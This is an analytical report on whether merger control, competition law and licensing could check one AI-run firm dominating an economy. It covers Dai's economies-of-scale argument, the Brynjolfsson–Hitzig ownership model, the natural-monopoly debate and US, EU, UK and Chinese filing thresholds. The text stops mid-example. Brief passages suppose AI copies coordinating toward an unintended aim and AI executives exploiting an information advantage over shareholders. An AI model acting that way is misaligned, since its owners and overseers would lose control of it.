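# State approval and antitrust limits on economic concentration under advanced AI

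## The question and the legal terms it needs

Competition law, called antitrust law in the United States, limits how firms may gain and use power over the markets in which they sell. Licensing laws require a company to get a permit before it may do certain things, such as take deposits from the public or, in most countries, run trains. Legislators wrote both kinds of law with firms run by people in mind. Advanced AI means AI that can do most of the cognitive work that people do, including managing companies. If one such system, or the firm that owns it, came to run large parts of an economy, would it need a government's permission, and could the authorities stop it?

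Two writers on AI safety reached this question in June 2019. In *AGI will drastically increase economies of scale*, Wei Dai (2019) argued that copies of one artificial general intelligence (AGI, roughly what this report calls advanced AI) could work together without the conflicts of interest that make large human organisations unwieldy, so companies could grow far larger than they are now. Dai saw no reason, considering only efficiency and output, why one AGI should not control everything.

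Rohin Shah, an AI safety researcher preparing a newsletter summary of the post, replied in the comments. Shah found the argument compelling if such systems do what their overseers intend. But Shah did not expect any company to end up in that position, because institutions already exist to keep companies from gaining too much power. Shah worried more about a government that centralised its economy in this way and then escaped its voters' control. When Dai wrote that a single AGI running the whole economy would eliminate the inefficiencies of monopoly, Shah replied that this "requires government buy-in".

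Shah also gave a legal reason, which was that monopolies often want to merge even now and the law prevents them. Shah admitted having little confidence in this claim and repeating things heard elsewhere. Dai, who also claimed no great knowledge of the subject, quoted the American statute, which forbids a merger whose effect "may be substantially to lessen competition" or "tend to create a monopoly". Dai thought a merger of existing monopolies in different industries would do neither. Suppose one company already sells all the electricity in a country and another sells all the groceries. If they merge, buyers of each product still have one seller. Shah guessed that the spirit of the law would apply anyway, "but really I'd want to ask a social scientist or lawyer."

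"Government buy-in" may mean that a firm cannot act until an official approves, or only that officials could have stopped the firm and did not. Only the first is consent in the strict sense, which is permission from a public authority that a deal or activity must have to go ahead lawfully. The two differ greatly when the firm moves quickly and officials are slow, short of staff or unsure of their case. Which one a firm needs depends on the country, the industry and above all how the firm grows, so Shah's claim could be right about one step in a company's expansion but not the next.

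Dai's post supposed that some countries would nationalise their productive resources and place them under one AGI to outcompete the rest. The government would then own the resources and need only its own permission, so the question of approval is harder when the owner is a private firm.

### An example company

Suppose an AI developer with revenue of about $70 billion a year has until now sold access to its models, and wants to enter banking, freight rail, electricity and groceries. It could buy firms already in those industries. It could start its own businesses by founding a bank, laying track, building power stations and opening shops. Or it could leave existing firms with their present owners and use its AI to manage them under contract for a fee. Banks, railways and electricity companies usually answer to specialised regulators, while a grocer needs little more than premises and a food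 inspection.

Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, is already a company of this size. It had revenue of $17 billion in the third quarter of 2026, up from $1.4 billion a year earlier, as Nolan reported in *Anthropic’s growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter* (2026). Four such quarters would total $68 billion. The company also had $146.6 billion in cash, short-term investments and available credit, which gives some idea of what a developer of this size could spend on acquisitions. But it also had to cover an operating loss of $567 million for the quarter and about $895 billion in spending commitments, mostly for computing and infrastructure.

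All this is still small relative to the world economy. Rose Hadshar's *Extreme power concentration*, a profile for the careers-advice charity 80,000 Hours, notes that no company earns as much as 1% of world GDP. Walmart has the largest revenue, $680 billion against a world GDP of $110 trillion, or about 0.6%. Even that overstates Walmart's share of the economy, because revenue includes the cost of goods bought from other firms, while GDP counts only the value added at each stage.

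By the same rough measure, the example company stands at 0.06%, a tenth of Walmart's figure, and its revenue would have to grow almost sixteenfold to reach 1%. Anthropic's revenue grew twelvefold in a year. Its quarterly growth has since dropped from 144% to 47%, but even 47% a quarter would produce sixteenfold growth in under two years, though that rate probably will not last. The arithmetic shows how little time an authority might have between first noticing such a firm and facing one larger than any it has dealt with.

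### Markets and the authorities that watch them

Competition lawyers usually measure a firm's power within a relevant market, the set of products and places that buyers treat as close substitutes, rather than against the whole economy. If shoppers in Leeds can switch to a second supermarket across town when the first raises its prices, the two shops are in one market. A supermarket in Madrid is outside that market, and so is a bank in Leeds, because a mortgage is no substitute for groceries. A tiny firm can therefore hold a monopoly while an enormous one has little power in any relevant market. If the example company won a tenth of the sales in each of its four industries, it would be among the largest businesses in any country, but a lawyer might still find no market that it dominated. Dai's doubt about mergers across industries comes from this way of measuring.

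A competition authority is a public body that investigates firms under competition law and, depending on the country, decides cases itself or takes them to court. The United States has two at federal level, the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) and the Antitrust Division of the Department of Justice (DOJ). Companies planning a large merger file with both, but only one reviews the deal, and the two staffs decide which beforehand, according to the FTC. Statute and habit settle much of this in advance. An older FTC fact sheet lists banks and railroads among the industries in which the DOJ has sole antitrust jurisdiction, and notes that the FTC puts most of its resources into parts of the economy where consumer spending is high. Under this division, the DOJ would review the example company's purchases of its bank and railway, and the FTC would probably review its purchase of the grocery chain. No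 single office would examine the purchases as parts of one plan unless someone deliberately arranged it.

States and private parties can sue if the federal agencies do not. A state attorney general, the state's chief legal officer, may bring a federal antitrust suit on behalf of the state's residents or enforce the state's own antitrust law, according to an FTC guide. Private parties harmed by a violation can sue for three times their losses and for a court order against the practice, according to another FTC guide.

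Outside the United States, the main antitrust authorities are the European Commission (the European Union's executive body), the United Kingdom's Competition and Markets Authority (CMA), and China's State Administration for Market Regulation (SAMR). Each can review a deal between foreign companies that do enough business in its territory, so a worldwide acquisition may need clearance from several of them.

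The president now has more control over the federal government's antitrust enforcement. When Congress created the FTC in 1914, it allowed commissioners to be removed only for inefficiency, neglect of duty or malfeasance. President Trump dismissed one commissioner, Rebecca Kelly Slaughter, in March 2025 without alleging any of these; the stated reason was that her service did not fit the administration's priorities. NPR's *Supreme Court cements Trump's power over agencies long considered independent* (2026) reports that the Court ruled 6–3 in June 2026 that the dismissal was lawful, overturning a 1935 precedent. The president could already dismiss the head of the DOJ's antitrust work at will. A firm the White House favours may now have less to fear from either agency, though the president cannot dismiss a state attorney general or stop a private plaintiff from suing.

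### Four kinds of legal limit

Four kinds of law could stop the example company. They differ mainly in who has to act, and they are easiest to tell apart by what happens if the authority does nothing.

| Kind of limit | What the firm must do first | Who must act to stop the firm | If the authority does nothing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prior approval | Apply and obtain a yes | No one; withholding the yes is enough | The firm may not proceed |
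| Notification with a waiting period | File and wait | The authority, by objecting or suing | The firm may proceed once the period ends |
| Prohibition after the fact | Nothing | The authority or an injured party, by proving a breach | The firm carries on |
| Licence that can be withdrawn | Obtain the licence, then keep to its conditions | The authority, by revoking the licence | The firm carries on |

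Shah's phrase at first suggests prior approval. Under such a rule, the firm has to make its case, and it cannot proceed if the government refuses or fails to decide. Some American mergers fall under this rule because of their industry. The FTC notes that, besides antitrust review, they need approval from another regulator, which applies a "public interest" standard. That standard leaves room for objections that have nothing to do with competition in a relevant market.

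Most large American mergers are subject to the second kind of limit. The Hart-Scott-Rodino Act (*15 USC 18a*) bars acquisitions above a certain value until both sides have notified the government and a waiting period has expired. According to the FTC, the wait is normally 30 days, or 15 for a bankruptcy or a cash tender offer (a public offer to buy shares for cash). During the wait, the reviewing agency may end it early, let it run out, or issue a "second request" for business documents and data. After a second request, the companies cannot close until they have substantially complied and then, typically, waited another 30 days. The agency must then drop the matter, negotiate a settlement that restores competition, or ask a federal court for an injunction. The companies may close unless a court order stops them.

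No official has approved the merger at this point, though newspapers call this winning approval. The companies have told the government what they plan to do, and the government has not obtained an order against it. Even if the agencies do nothing now, they may still sue after the merger closes, and they may also sue over mergers too small to report. If they sue, they need to show that harm to competition is likely, but not that it is certain, as the Congressional Research Service's *Pre-Merger Review and Challenges Under the Clayton Act* explains. The procedure can also stop a merger without a lawsuit, because companies sometimes abandon a deal when they learn that the agency will probably challenge it. This depends on the companies believing that the agency would go to court and might win, and Dai's point about monopolies in different industries is a reason for them to doubt it. The European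 Commission's review is closer to prior approval, because a deal that companies must notify to the Commission may not close until the Commission clears it or its deadline passes without a decision.

Under a prohibition enforced after the fact, a firm can act without first getting approval. The main American example is the rule against monopolisation, which means gaining or keeping monopoly power by conduct that shuts rivals out. The European Union's counterpart is the rule against abuse of dominance. The example company would not have to notify a competition authority before opening a shop or cutting the price of freight. Someone else would have to notice the harm, collect the evidence and prove the breach, and such cases commonly take years. If AI systems were managing the company, its business might have changed several times before judgment.

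The fourth kind, a licence, starts as a prior approval and continues to bind the firm after it opens. A bank may take deposits only while its supervisor leaves its licence in place, so the supervisor can keep influencing the bank's conduct. That influence weakens as the firm grows. Regulators can close a small bank over a weekend and move its depositors to another. But revoking the licence of the only railway that carries a region's grain would stop the grain shipments, and the railway's managers would know this. The threat to revoke is then only as credible as the regulator's ability to find someone else to run the trains.

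## Why advanced AI could let one firm run much of an economy

No company earns even 1% of world GDP, partly because of competition law and partly because large firms are hard to run. Beyond some size, another division costs more in supervision, delay and mistakes than it brings in, and most firms stop growing at about that point without government intervention. If advanced AI removed much of this cost, competition law would have to restrain firms whose growth is now limited by the difficulty of managing them.

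### What limits the size of firms today

In 1937 the economist Ronald Coase asked why firms exist when people could buy every service they need in a market. He answered that buying has costs beyond the price. A grocer who hires a haulier must find one, agree a price and check that the goods arrive. The grocer will employ drivers directly if managing them costs less than arranging and checking each delivery. On this view, a firm grows until managing one more activity costs as much as buying it from someone else.

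Part of the work of management is communication. If ten departments all deal with one another directly, each has to keep nine others informed, which makes 90 links; with a hundred departments there are 9,900. Brynjolfsson and Hitzig (2025), in *AI's Use of Knowledge in Society*, point out that a central headquarters cuts this to one link per department. But then somebody at headquarters has to read and understand everything that arrives, and a person can take in only so much.

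Staff also have their own interests. The owner (the principal) wants profit, while an employee (the agent) may want a bigger budget or an easier job. Economists call this the principal-agent problem. For example, branch managers who expect head office to cut their budgets will ask for more than they need. Owners respond with audits, bonuses and layers of supervisors, who also need monitoring.

Some knowledge never reaches head office. Friedrich Hayek based a 1945 essay against central planning on the argument that no planner could collect what people on the spot know, such as which lorry is about to travel half empty. He was writing about whole economies, but the head office of a large company has the same problem on a smaller scale.

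Advanced AI could weaken each of these limits. An owner could fill every job with copies of one system, all with the same aims. In *What fully automated firms will look like*, the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel imagines copies of a single AI chief executive replacing Google's 30,000 middle managers and answering every customer. The copies would pass what they learn to a central system, and how much that system could attend to would depend only on how many chips the firm gave it. Patel was only 25% sure that the essay roughly describes how such firms will work. Sales records and transcripts already turn some of what a shopkeeper knows into data that a computer elsewhere can use.

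### Dai's argument and its forerunners

Dai's 2019 post builds on advantages that large firms already have. They can spread the cost of a factory or a piece of software over more sales, and some products, such as telephone networks, become more useful to each customer as others join. Dai added that monopolies in different industries could also gain by merging. Suppose an electricity monopolist spends 5 cents to produce a unit of power and charges 12. A grocery monopolist has a freezer that would earn 8 cents for each unit of power it used, so the freezer stays off, although running it would create 3 cents of value per unit. A merged company would charge its own shops 5 cents and switch the freezer on. Economists call the value of such missed trades deadweight loss.

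Dai weighed these savings against the costs of coordination, which rise faster than the number of workers when those workers are human. Companies stop growing when the costs catch up with the savings. Dai thought nearly all coordination costs come from differences in values, and these would disappear if every worker were an AI that did what the chief executive intended. For example, an AI with the same aims as its manager would have no reason to exaggerate how long a job takes, as a human employee might. The savings from size would remain with little to offset them, so companies would grow much larger.

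*Superintelligence* (2014), by the philosopher Nick Bostrom, contains many of the points Dai later made. Bostrom wrote that bureaucracy and disloyalty hold back human organisations as they grow, whereas the parts of an AI system need not have preferences of their own. He was thinking of one AI project pulling ahead of its rivals, and added that such a project would have no disgruntled employees for a competitor to poach.

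Dai also recalled Carl Shulman's *Whole Brain Emulation and the Evolution of Superorganisms* (2010), which discusses organisations of emulations, or detailed computer copies of human brains. Dai thought that organisations of AI systems could grow larger than these. Copies of one person share the same values and talents, so an organisation of emulations must choose between staff who agree and staff who excel at different jobs. Copies of an AI could specialise in different jobs and would probably keep the same aims.

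All this assumes that the AI's aims match its owner's. If the copies shared an unintended aim, they would coordinate just as smoothly to pursue it. Patel also expects the principal-agent problem to reappear in a worse form between the AI executives and the shareholders, because the executives would know everything about the firm while the shareholders would know about as little as they do now.

### When central ownership pays

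Brynjolfsson and Hitzig offer a way to work out how far a firm should grow, which Dai did not. Their mathematical model has two local managers and a headquarters, like two cafés and the franchise company behind them. Either the managers or headquarters can own the shops and ovens. Everyone then decides how much effort to put into the business, for instance into learning what the neighbourhood likes to eat. No contract can specify this effort in advance, so people put in more when they expect a larger share of the proceeds. Ownership matters because it determines what each side could do if the other walked away. For example, a manager who owns the ovens could keep selling cakes alone.

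In the model, headquarters and two managers divide the proceeds by the Shapley value, a rule from game theory that gives each party the average of what it adds across all the orders in which the three could join the business. A given manager joins last in a third of the orders, and joins after headquarters but before the other manager in a sixth. In the remaining half, the manager joins before headquarters and so adds only what one person can produce alone.

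Two numbers then matter. The coordination multiplier, λ, measures how many times more an extra unit of effort yields when headquarters directs both cafés' assets together instead of one café's. Local autonomy, α, is the fraction of the one-café yield that a manager could get without headquarters, from 0 for a manager who can do nothing alone to 1 for a manager who loses nothing. Write v for the extra yield when a manager works with headquarters and one café's assets. Leaving out a part that the model treats as equal under both arrangements, a manager's reward for extra effort is:

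- λv/6 if headquarters owns both cafés
- v/6 + αv/2 if each manager owns one

The reward is larger under central ownership when λ > 1 + 3α. At α = 0.2, λ must exceed 1.6, so joint direction has to raise the yield of a manager's effort by more than 60%. If managers can do nothing alone (α = 0), any gain from coordination is enough. If they lose nothing by working alone (α = 1), coordination has to make their effort more than four times as productive. The condition is sufficient but not necessary, because headquarters always has more reason to invest when it owns the assets, and this can favor central ownership even when λ is lower.

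So far we have assumed that headquarters can make full use of whatever it owns. Now suppose that a café is worthless without its manager's knowledge, and that the manager cannot pass that knowledge on. When headquarters works with one manager, it can run only that manager's café, even if it owns both. The multiplier no longer applies, so the manager's reward under central ownership falls to v/6. Under local ownership it is still v/6 + αv/2, while headquarters has the same incentive either way. Local ownership is then better, as Hayek concluded, however large the possible gains from coordination.

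AI reverses this result if it can put the knowledge into a form that headquarters can store and copy. Headquarters can then own the knowledge along with the ovens, and the test is again whether λ exceeds 1 + 3α. Brynjolfsson and Hitzig give the example of Walmart, whose head office can now learn from till data what only a local shopkeeper used to know. They accept that AI could also pass knowledge from head office to local branches, so that a café could manage without its head office, but they expect businesses to centralise wherever their parts depend heavily on each other.

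Headquarters must also be able to process the information it receives. If there are N identical cafés and headquarters can handle K of them, the sufficient condition becomes λ > (N/K) × (1 + α(N + 1)/(N − 1)). With 100 cafés and α = 0.2, λ has to exceed 12 if headquarters can handle only 10 cafés, and a value that high is hardly plausible. The threshold falls to 2.4 if headquarters can handle 50 and to 1.2 if it can handle all 100. More computing power could therefore make a large chain worth owning even if the cafés themselves stayed the same.

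The example company owns a bank, a railway, power stations and grocery shops, and its λ may be small. Shops need freight and electricity, so a single owner could time the trains to suit the shops and the freezers to suit the power stations. It is harder to see what a bank gains from being run by the same headquarters as a railway. If λ is close to 1, the condition fails for any manager with real autonomy. The model supports one firm owning all the cafés more strongly than one firm owning everything. Dai's argument might narrow the gap, since a copy of the owner's AI presumably needs no share of the proceeds to work hard, so local ownership would lose its advantage. But common ownership would still bring only a small gain where there is little to coordinate.

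The evidence that Brynjolfsson and Hitzig review comes mostly from retail. In the 1980s Mrs. Fields Cookies used software at headquarters to tell each branch when to mix dough, what to bake and when to hand out free samples. Walmart began linking its stores by satellite in 1987, and its central buyers decided what each store would stock. The four largest American retailers had less than 15% of retail sales in the 1970s and have over 40% today. Across the US private sector, the share of the top four firms in an industry has risen by 5 to 8 percentage points since the late 1990s, and several studies link such increases to spending on information technology. All this fits the model, though other causes may have contributed. Nearly all of this growth was also within individual industries. Computers helped Walmart run more shops, but that doesn't show they would help it run a bank.

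Brynjolfsson and Hitzig also describe forces that would keep decisions local. Systems that learn from past data may fail in rare situations, where a person on the spot does better. Distance also causes delay. A signal takes roughly 4 to 21 minutes to reach Mars, so a rover there must act by itself, and even milliseconds can matter for a trading program or a military drone. People may insist on a human judge or therapist, or the law may require one, and competition rules could prevent centralisation even where it is efficient. They expect the technical obstacles to cover a shrinking share of the economy, but make no such forecast about the law.

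### Crane on scale and scope

In *Antitrust After the Coming Wave*, the law professor Crane (2024) gives an account of how AI could carry a firm from one industry into another. Crane's account depends on economies of scale, which are savings from making more of the same thing, and economies of scope, which are savings from making different things in one firm.

Crane describes a loop in which a system with more users collects more data, makes better predictions and so attracts more users. The example is Google's lead in search, where Microsoft's Bing struggled to catch up despite ample funding. Crane finds it hard to see a size beyond which further growth would harm such a firm.

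The claim about scope matters more here. Designing a car and designing a shoe are very different problems for human engineers, but they may be similar optimisation problems for an AI. Crane imagines a system that first writes insurance, then learns to prevent fires, and goes on to build houses, cars and aeroplanes. Even finite savings of this kind would be enough for one firm to run much of an economy if the same system did scores or hundreds of previously unrelated activities well.

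Crane acknowledges that this is uncertain. Returns to scale may flatten, which would leave room for several competitors, and returns to scope depend on whether systems get worse at each task as they become more general. Crane had thin evidence on the second point, from a 2019 study in which an AI's performance did not suffer as it learned new video games. General-purpose models have since become the industry's standard product, so this part of the forecast looks more plausible now. But making aeroplanes also requires factories, suppliers and safety certificates. Crane expects robots and new manufacturing methods to make production easier to expand over "years or decades".

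When Congress passed the Sherman Act, the main American antitrust statute, in 1890, many economists already believed that industries with large fixed costs must end in monopoly or collusion. Courts rejected the argument, and competition survived. The government later broke up Standard Oil and AT&T with little or no loss of efficiency, in Crane's account, because larger size had stopped making firms more efficient well before they became monopolies. Crane thinks AI will be different. If keeping firms small meant going without lifesaving medicines and much cheaper goods, voters would stop supporting it, and governments would have to regulate the giant firms' AI systems instead. That conclusion follows only if the savings are as large as Crane supposes, and nobody has yet measured them.

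### Could one giant firm work?

Shah doubted that clashing interests were the main trouble with large organisations. In Shah's experience, the problem was that a large company's plan was too big and complicated for an employee to understand easily, so even loyal AI copies might have to spend a great deal of effort explaining it to one another. Dai replied that they would not need to under what the economist Robin Hanson calls the "divisions" model, in which each division works like a separate company and the chief executive steps in only on the rare occasions when coordination is worthwhile.

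Shah then pointed out that this arrangement would lose a benefit of competition. When separate companies compete, the bad ones fail and everyone can see which methods worked, but divisions of one firm survive or fail together. Dai thought the firm could keep separate accounts and close any division that lost money without helping the rest. Shah answered that this would be difficult if each division had become the only supplier of its product, but was not sure that would happen. By the end, Shah was more convinced that differing interests are the larger problem. Dai still had some doubt, because Hanson had written that even people with identical values may coordinate poorly.

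A giant firm is easier to imagine if its divisions run almost independently, but that independence also reduces the benefit of combining them. Common ownership of a bank and a railway, for example, would then bring only lower internal prices and an occasional useful intervention by the owner.

Patel is also unsure that the result would be a single "gigafirm". Planning inside a company can be quicker than a market, but the plans need an outside test, which profits and losses provide today. A company that had absorbed its competitors and suppliers could no longer compare its costs with theirs. Crane agrees, but thinks AI may be able to measure efficiency directly, without that comparison. No one knows whether it could do so across most of an economy.

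Rose Hadshar, who wrote the 80,000 Hours profile of power concentration, is fairly unsure that Dai's argument is right. One reason is that many specialised systems might outperform copies of a single general one. This idea comes from Eric Drexler, who proposed that AI would develop as separate services. Shah had pointed out that Dai's argument would not apply to such services, because their aims would probably conflict. Dai saw this as a reason for companies to replace them with one general system. Current industry practice does not settle the question, because the same general model often works through specialised copies and tools.

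Hadshar also suspects that a firm that solved the coordination problem would soon run into other limits. Copies of one system share its weaknesses. If the example company's AI had a blind spot, it might misprice loans and misroute trains at the same time, and an attacker who found a way into one business could use it on the others. A firm whose staff all think alike may also have fewer new ideas. Perfect loyalty among the copies would not solve either problem, because neither arises from conflicts of interest.

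### Is AI a natural monopoly?

A developer could spread into other industries more easily if it had no serious rival in AI. Some legal scholars, notably Tejas Narechania and Ganesh Sitaraman, think the AI industry may be a natural monopoly, meaning that one firm can supply the whole market more cheaply than two. Railways are the usual example, because a second track beside the first costs a great deal and may carry no extra freight. Training a leading model is likewise expensive, while answering one more question costs very little. Users also supply data that may help improve the next model.

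Goldstein and Salib (2026) reject this view in *AI Is not a Natural Monopoly*, an essay for the *Minnesota Law Review*. Their main argument is that followers can catch up cheaply. OpenAI spent over $100 million on training GPT-4, the best language model of 2023. In late 2024 the Chinese company DeepSeek reported training a much better model for just over $5 million. That figure leaves out DeepSeek's earlier research, as Goldstein and Salib acknowledge, but others can now use the results without repeating the research. The cost of training also matters less when the market is large. Spending $1 billion is not much of a barrier if it opens the way to more than $10 billion in revenue.

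They also think that user data matters much less than it used to. Developers now improve their models largely by reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts problems with checkable answers and training strengthens whatever led to the right ones. Progress then depends more on engineers who can devise good problems than on having the most customers. This weakens Crane's loop of users and data, at least for general-purpose models.

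The remaining argument is that some market power may be useful, because firms invest more in new technology when they can profit from it for a while. That is a reason to tolerate concentration, but it has no bearing on whether concentration will occur.

A foundation model is a large model that its developer or customers can adapt to many uses. In *Market Concentration Implications of Foundation Models* (2024), Korinek and Vipra expected intense competition among models somewhat behind the best, but a tendency towards concentration at the frontier, where training costs had roughly tripled each year for 15 years. They reported that OpenAI and Microsoft together took 69% of spending on generative AI in 2023, a figure that is now out of date. In the published version, *Concentrating intelligence* (2025), they describe competition among the leaders as fierce but still see economies of scale and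 scope that may lead to concentration.

The two positions are closer than they look. Goldstein and Salib cite an estimate that the cost of training a model to a given level of capability halves every eight months. If the best model costs $1 billion today, a newcomer could match it in two years for about $125 million. But if frontier costs kept tripling every year, the best model would by then cost about $9 billion. How much this gap matters depends on how much customers or rival businesses lose by using a model that is some months old.

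The most recent broad evidence comes from *Artificial Intelligence markets* (2026), by the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD). It counts 47 developers of language models in April 2026, up from 9 in January 2024. Quality-adjusted prices fell by nearly 80% over the same period. The OECD also tracks an "economic frontier", which consists of the best model available at each price. The number of developers with a model on this frontier rose from two to eight in three years, and models typically stay there for only a few months. But a cheap model of middling quality can be on the frontier, so not all eight developers necessarily have a claim to the best model in the world.

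Concentration is much higher among the firms that supply the developers. In 2023 Nvidia had 90% of the market for graphics processors, the chips that run most AI, and three companies had 74% of the market for cloud computing. The OECD expects the risks to competition to grow, partly because some firms own businesses at several stages, from data centres to finished products. Goldstein and Salib deliberately left chips, cloud computing and ownership across stages out of their analysis. Their case against monopoly is persuasive for models as things stand, but a firm that controlled the chips could still decide who builds new models.

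### Selling AI to an industry or running the industry

A firm could monopolize AI models without controlling the economy. It might sell its model to thousands of independent companies and own none of them, as an electricity supplier sells power to bakeries without running them. Conversely, five developers with equally good models might each own banks, railways and grocery chains. Korinek and Vipra wrote that if AI could do any cognitive task, the market for foundation models "would be the entire economy". Even if every business then bought AI, the sellers would not necessarily own those businesses.

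Goldstein and Salib show how large an AI developer could become without a monopoly. In their scenario for 2045, world GDP is $672 trillion and four AI companies have automated about 6% of the economy. Each has $10 trillion in annual revenue, but competition keeps profits to 1% of revenue. Each company's revenue would equal about 1.5% of world GDP, more than twice Walmart's figure today, but none could raise prices without losing customers to the others.

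A developer might still prefer to run businesses itself. Patel asks why a developer would pay another firm's markup if copies of its own AI could do the same work. A developer could also keep its best model for its own bank and sell competing banks an older one. The OECD lists selective access to the most capable models among the risks to competition. It mentions Anthropic's decision to release its Mythos models only to chosen companies, which Anthropic made for cybersecurity reasons.

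Carvalho (2025), in *The Political-Economic Risks of AI*, describes a scenario in which governments exempt AI companies from rules on land, energy and data to stay ahead of foreign rivals. The exemptions give those companies an advantage when they buy other firms, and what Carvalho calls an "AI black hole" absorbs industries such as energy and logistics. Carvalho considers this an unlikely worst case. It requires advanced AI to stay expensive and its methods to stay secret, and Carvalho thought cheap AI had become considerably more likely after DeepSeek released its R1 model in January 2025.

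Cheap AI on general sale might make firms smaller. According to the OECD's *Artificial intelligence and competitive dynamics in downstream markets*, AI may make it easier to enter an industry and reduce the minimum efficient scale, the smallest size at which a firm can keep its costs competitive. Coase's reasoning also allows for this, because AI could make it cheaper to find a haulier, agree terms and check deliveries, as well as to manage drivers. If the cost of contracting falls faster than the cost of managing, a grocer with its own lorries would do better to sell them and hire a haulier.

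Hadshar therefore thinks economies of scale would produce extreme concentration only in combination with a large gap in AI capabilities. If many countries or firms had similar systems, all of them could work out that bigger was better, and none would have an obvious way to outgrow the rest. But five equally capable conglomerates would still have good reason to merge if each expected to gain from the savings Dai describes, and whether they could would depend on merger law.

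## Which deals must be reported to a competition authority

Several giant conglomerates that wanted to merge would have to report the deal to competition authorities on more than one continent. But a firm can also reach that size through many smaller deals, and the authorities learn in advance only about the ones that the parties must report. The duty to report depends on the deal's size, where the two firms sell and, in most countries, whether the buyer gains control, meaning the power to decide the other firm's strategy.

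### Filing in the United States

Under the Hart-Scott-Rodino Act, whether a deal must be reported depends mainly on its value. Since February 17, 2026, a buyer need not file if it would hold $133.9 million or less of the other company's shares and assets, according to the Federal Trade Commission's *Revised Jurisdictional Thresholds for Section 7A of the Clayton Act* (2026). Above $535.5 million, both sides must file regardless of their size. Between those amounts, they must file only if, roughly, one side has annual sales or total assets of at least $267.8 million and the other has at least $26.8 million.

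Under the U.S. Code, these figures cover everything the buyer would hold in the target after the deal, so buying a company in stages does not avoid a filing. But a buyer can avoid filing by buying many small companies. The example company could spend $13 billion on a hundred grocers, bought from a hundred different owners for $130 million each, without filing. Many bank purchases are also exempt because they already need a banking regulator's approval.

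Buyer and seller each send the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) and the Department of Justice a form with data on the industry, the deal and their own businesses. The buyer also pays a fee, which is $440,000 for a $2 billion purchase. In February 2025 the FTC introduced a new form that required more information about the companies' structure and the markets in which they compete, but a federal court in Texas struck it down a year later. The agencies are accepting the old form again while the FTC appeals, though they consider it insufficient for modern mergers, according to their *Hart-Scott-Rodino Annual Report for Fiscal Year 2025*.

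The usual 30-day wait then begins. If the agency makes a second request for documents, only a federal court can extend the final 30-day wait after compliance without the companies' consent. The companies often agree to give the agency longer. The DOJ's model agreement of July 2026 cut the usual period after compliance from 90 days to 60, according to Steptoe's *A First and a Half Request*.

On July 23, 2026, the Justice Department (DOJ) also revived a faster option, in which companies first hand over documents on the issues that could decide the matter. According to the law firm Paul, Weiss's briefing *DOJ Implements Expedited Consideration Merger Review Process*, the DOJ offers a meeting with its antitrust leadership within 21 days of receiving them. Within 14 days of the meeting, it says whether it will close the case, narrow its request or insist on all of it. It may still sue afterwards.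 The FTC had announced no equivalent.

Complying fully with a second request can take months, because people have to find and check many documents. A company whose AI could do this in days would start the agency's final 30-day review period much sooner. The agency would then need comparable tools to read what it received.

The Act lets the agencies sue over a deal "at any time", even after the waiting period ends, so the end of that period is not an approval. Suing is less effective once the two businesses have combined. Before Congress passed the Act in 1976, courts often would not unwind a completed merger even if the government could show it was unlawful.

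### How many deals the agencies investigate

Companies reported 2,006 deals in the fiscal year that ended in September 2025. The agencies could have issued second requests in 1,944 of these and did so in 41, or 2.1%. The share was 2.7% for deals worth $1 billion to $10 billion and 21% for the 19 deals above $10 billion. A second request is much more likely when the buyer and the target compete, so the odds would be even lower for most purchases by the example company.

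The number of filings has since risen. Robinson (2026), in *November HSR reported transactions jump to 260 as fiscal 2027 moves ahead*, reports a preliminary total of 2,555 for fiscal 2026, though the preliminary figure for 2025 was about 4.5% too high.

In-depth investigations do not seem to increase as fast as filings when filings surge. Reported deals more than doubled between fiscal 2020 and 2021, from 1,637 to 3,520, but second requests, which begin in-depth investigations, rose only from 48 to 66. A firm that used AI to find, value and negotiate acquisitions could send the agencies far more filings than they are used to, each with its own 30-day waiting period.

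A company that fails to make a required filing faces a civil penalty of up to $53,088 a day at the 2025 rate, or about $19.4 million over a year. That is about 1% of the price of a $2 billion company. Repeated violations can cost more. The investment firm KKR, which the DOJ accused of altering documents and sometimes failing to file, faces a proposed penalty of $250 million, with a court deadline of December 22, 2026.

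The buyer also may not start running the target during the waiting period. Three oil companies, XCL, Verdun and EP Energy, agreed to pay $5.6 million after the FTC alleged that EP had let the other two take over significant parts of its daily operations before the purchase closed. An AI developer that put its system in charge of a target's operations during the waiting period would risk the same charge.

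### Europe, China and the United Kingdom

In China and the European Union, companies may not close a notifiable deal until the authority clears it or the deadline passes, though the authority normally issues a decision before then. The European Commission has 25 working days for a first review and another 90 for an in-depth one, and both periods can be extended. China's SAMR has up to 180 days over three stages and can suspend the review period. In both places, the review period begins only once the authority has a complete filing, and companies often spend months in preliminary talks before that.

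The Commission can fine a company up to 10% of its worldwide annual sales for closing a notifiable deal before the Commission approves it. For the example company, the maximum fine would be $7 billion. China has a similar maximum for deals that may harm competition.

Many deals fall outside the EU and Chinese systems, which are based on the companies' sales rather than the deal's price. The EU's main test is met when the companies have combined worldwide sales above €5 billion and at least two of them each have EU sales above €250 million. An alternative test with lower thresholds covers companies with substantial sales in at least three member states. China requires at least two of the companies to each have sales there of more than 800 million yuan (roughly $110 million), and also sets a minimum for their combined sales. A deal to buy a start-up with few customers may therefore not have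 to be reported in either place, even if the price is high.

Germany has partly closed this gap. A purchase for more than €400 million can need clearance there even if the target sells very little, as long as the target has substantial operations in the country.

A deal normally has to be reported only if the buyer also gains control. In the EU, control means decisive influence, which usually comes from a majority of the votes or a veto over the budget, the business plan or senior appointments. Germany can also review the purchase of a 25% stake, or of a smaller one that brings "competitively significant influence".

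The United Kingdom uses a lower standard, material influence, which is the ability to affect another firm's policy without deciding it. The Competition and Markets Authority (CMA) usually presumes material influence when an investor holds more than 25% of the votes, and it may examine stakes of 15% or more. It also considers board seats, the investor's expertise and contracts that leave one firm dependent on the other.

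Companies do not have to notify the UK's Competition and Markets Authority (CMA) of a deal, though many do so to avoid trouble later. The CMA can open its own review until four months after a deal has closed and become public, and it can order the companies to keep their businesses separate in the meantime. It can review a deal only if the deal meets one of several size tests, such as the target having UK sales above £100 million, or the two firms together supplying at least 25% of some product in the UK and the deal increasing that share.

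A third test, in force since January 2025, matters more for a firm expanding into unrelated industries because the two parties need not compete. It applies if one party has at least a 33% share of supply and more than £350 million in UK sales, and the other has some connection with the UK. A large AI developer could meet this test in almost any purchase of a firm that does business in Britain.

### A $2 billion deal in three forms

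Suppose the example company wants freight-train scheduling software written by a smaller American corporation. The target has annual sales of $300 million, including €60 million in the EU, £20 million in the UK and none in China. The example company has large sales in all these places except China, and supplies a third of the AI models that British businesses buy.

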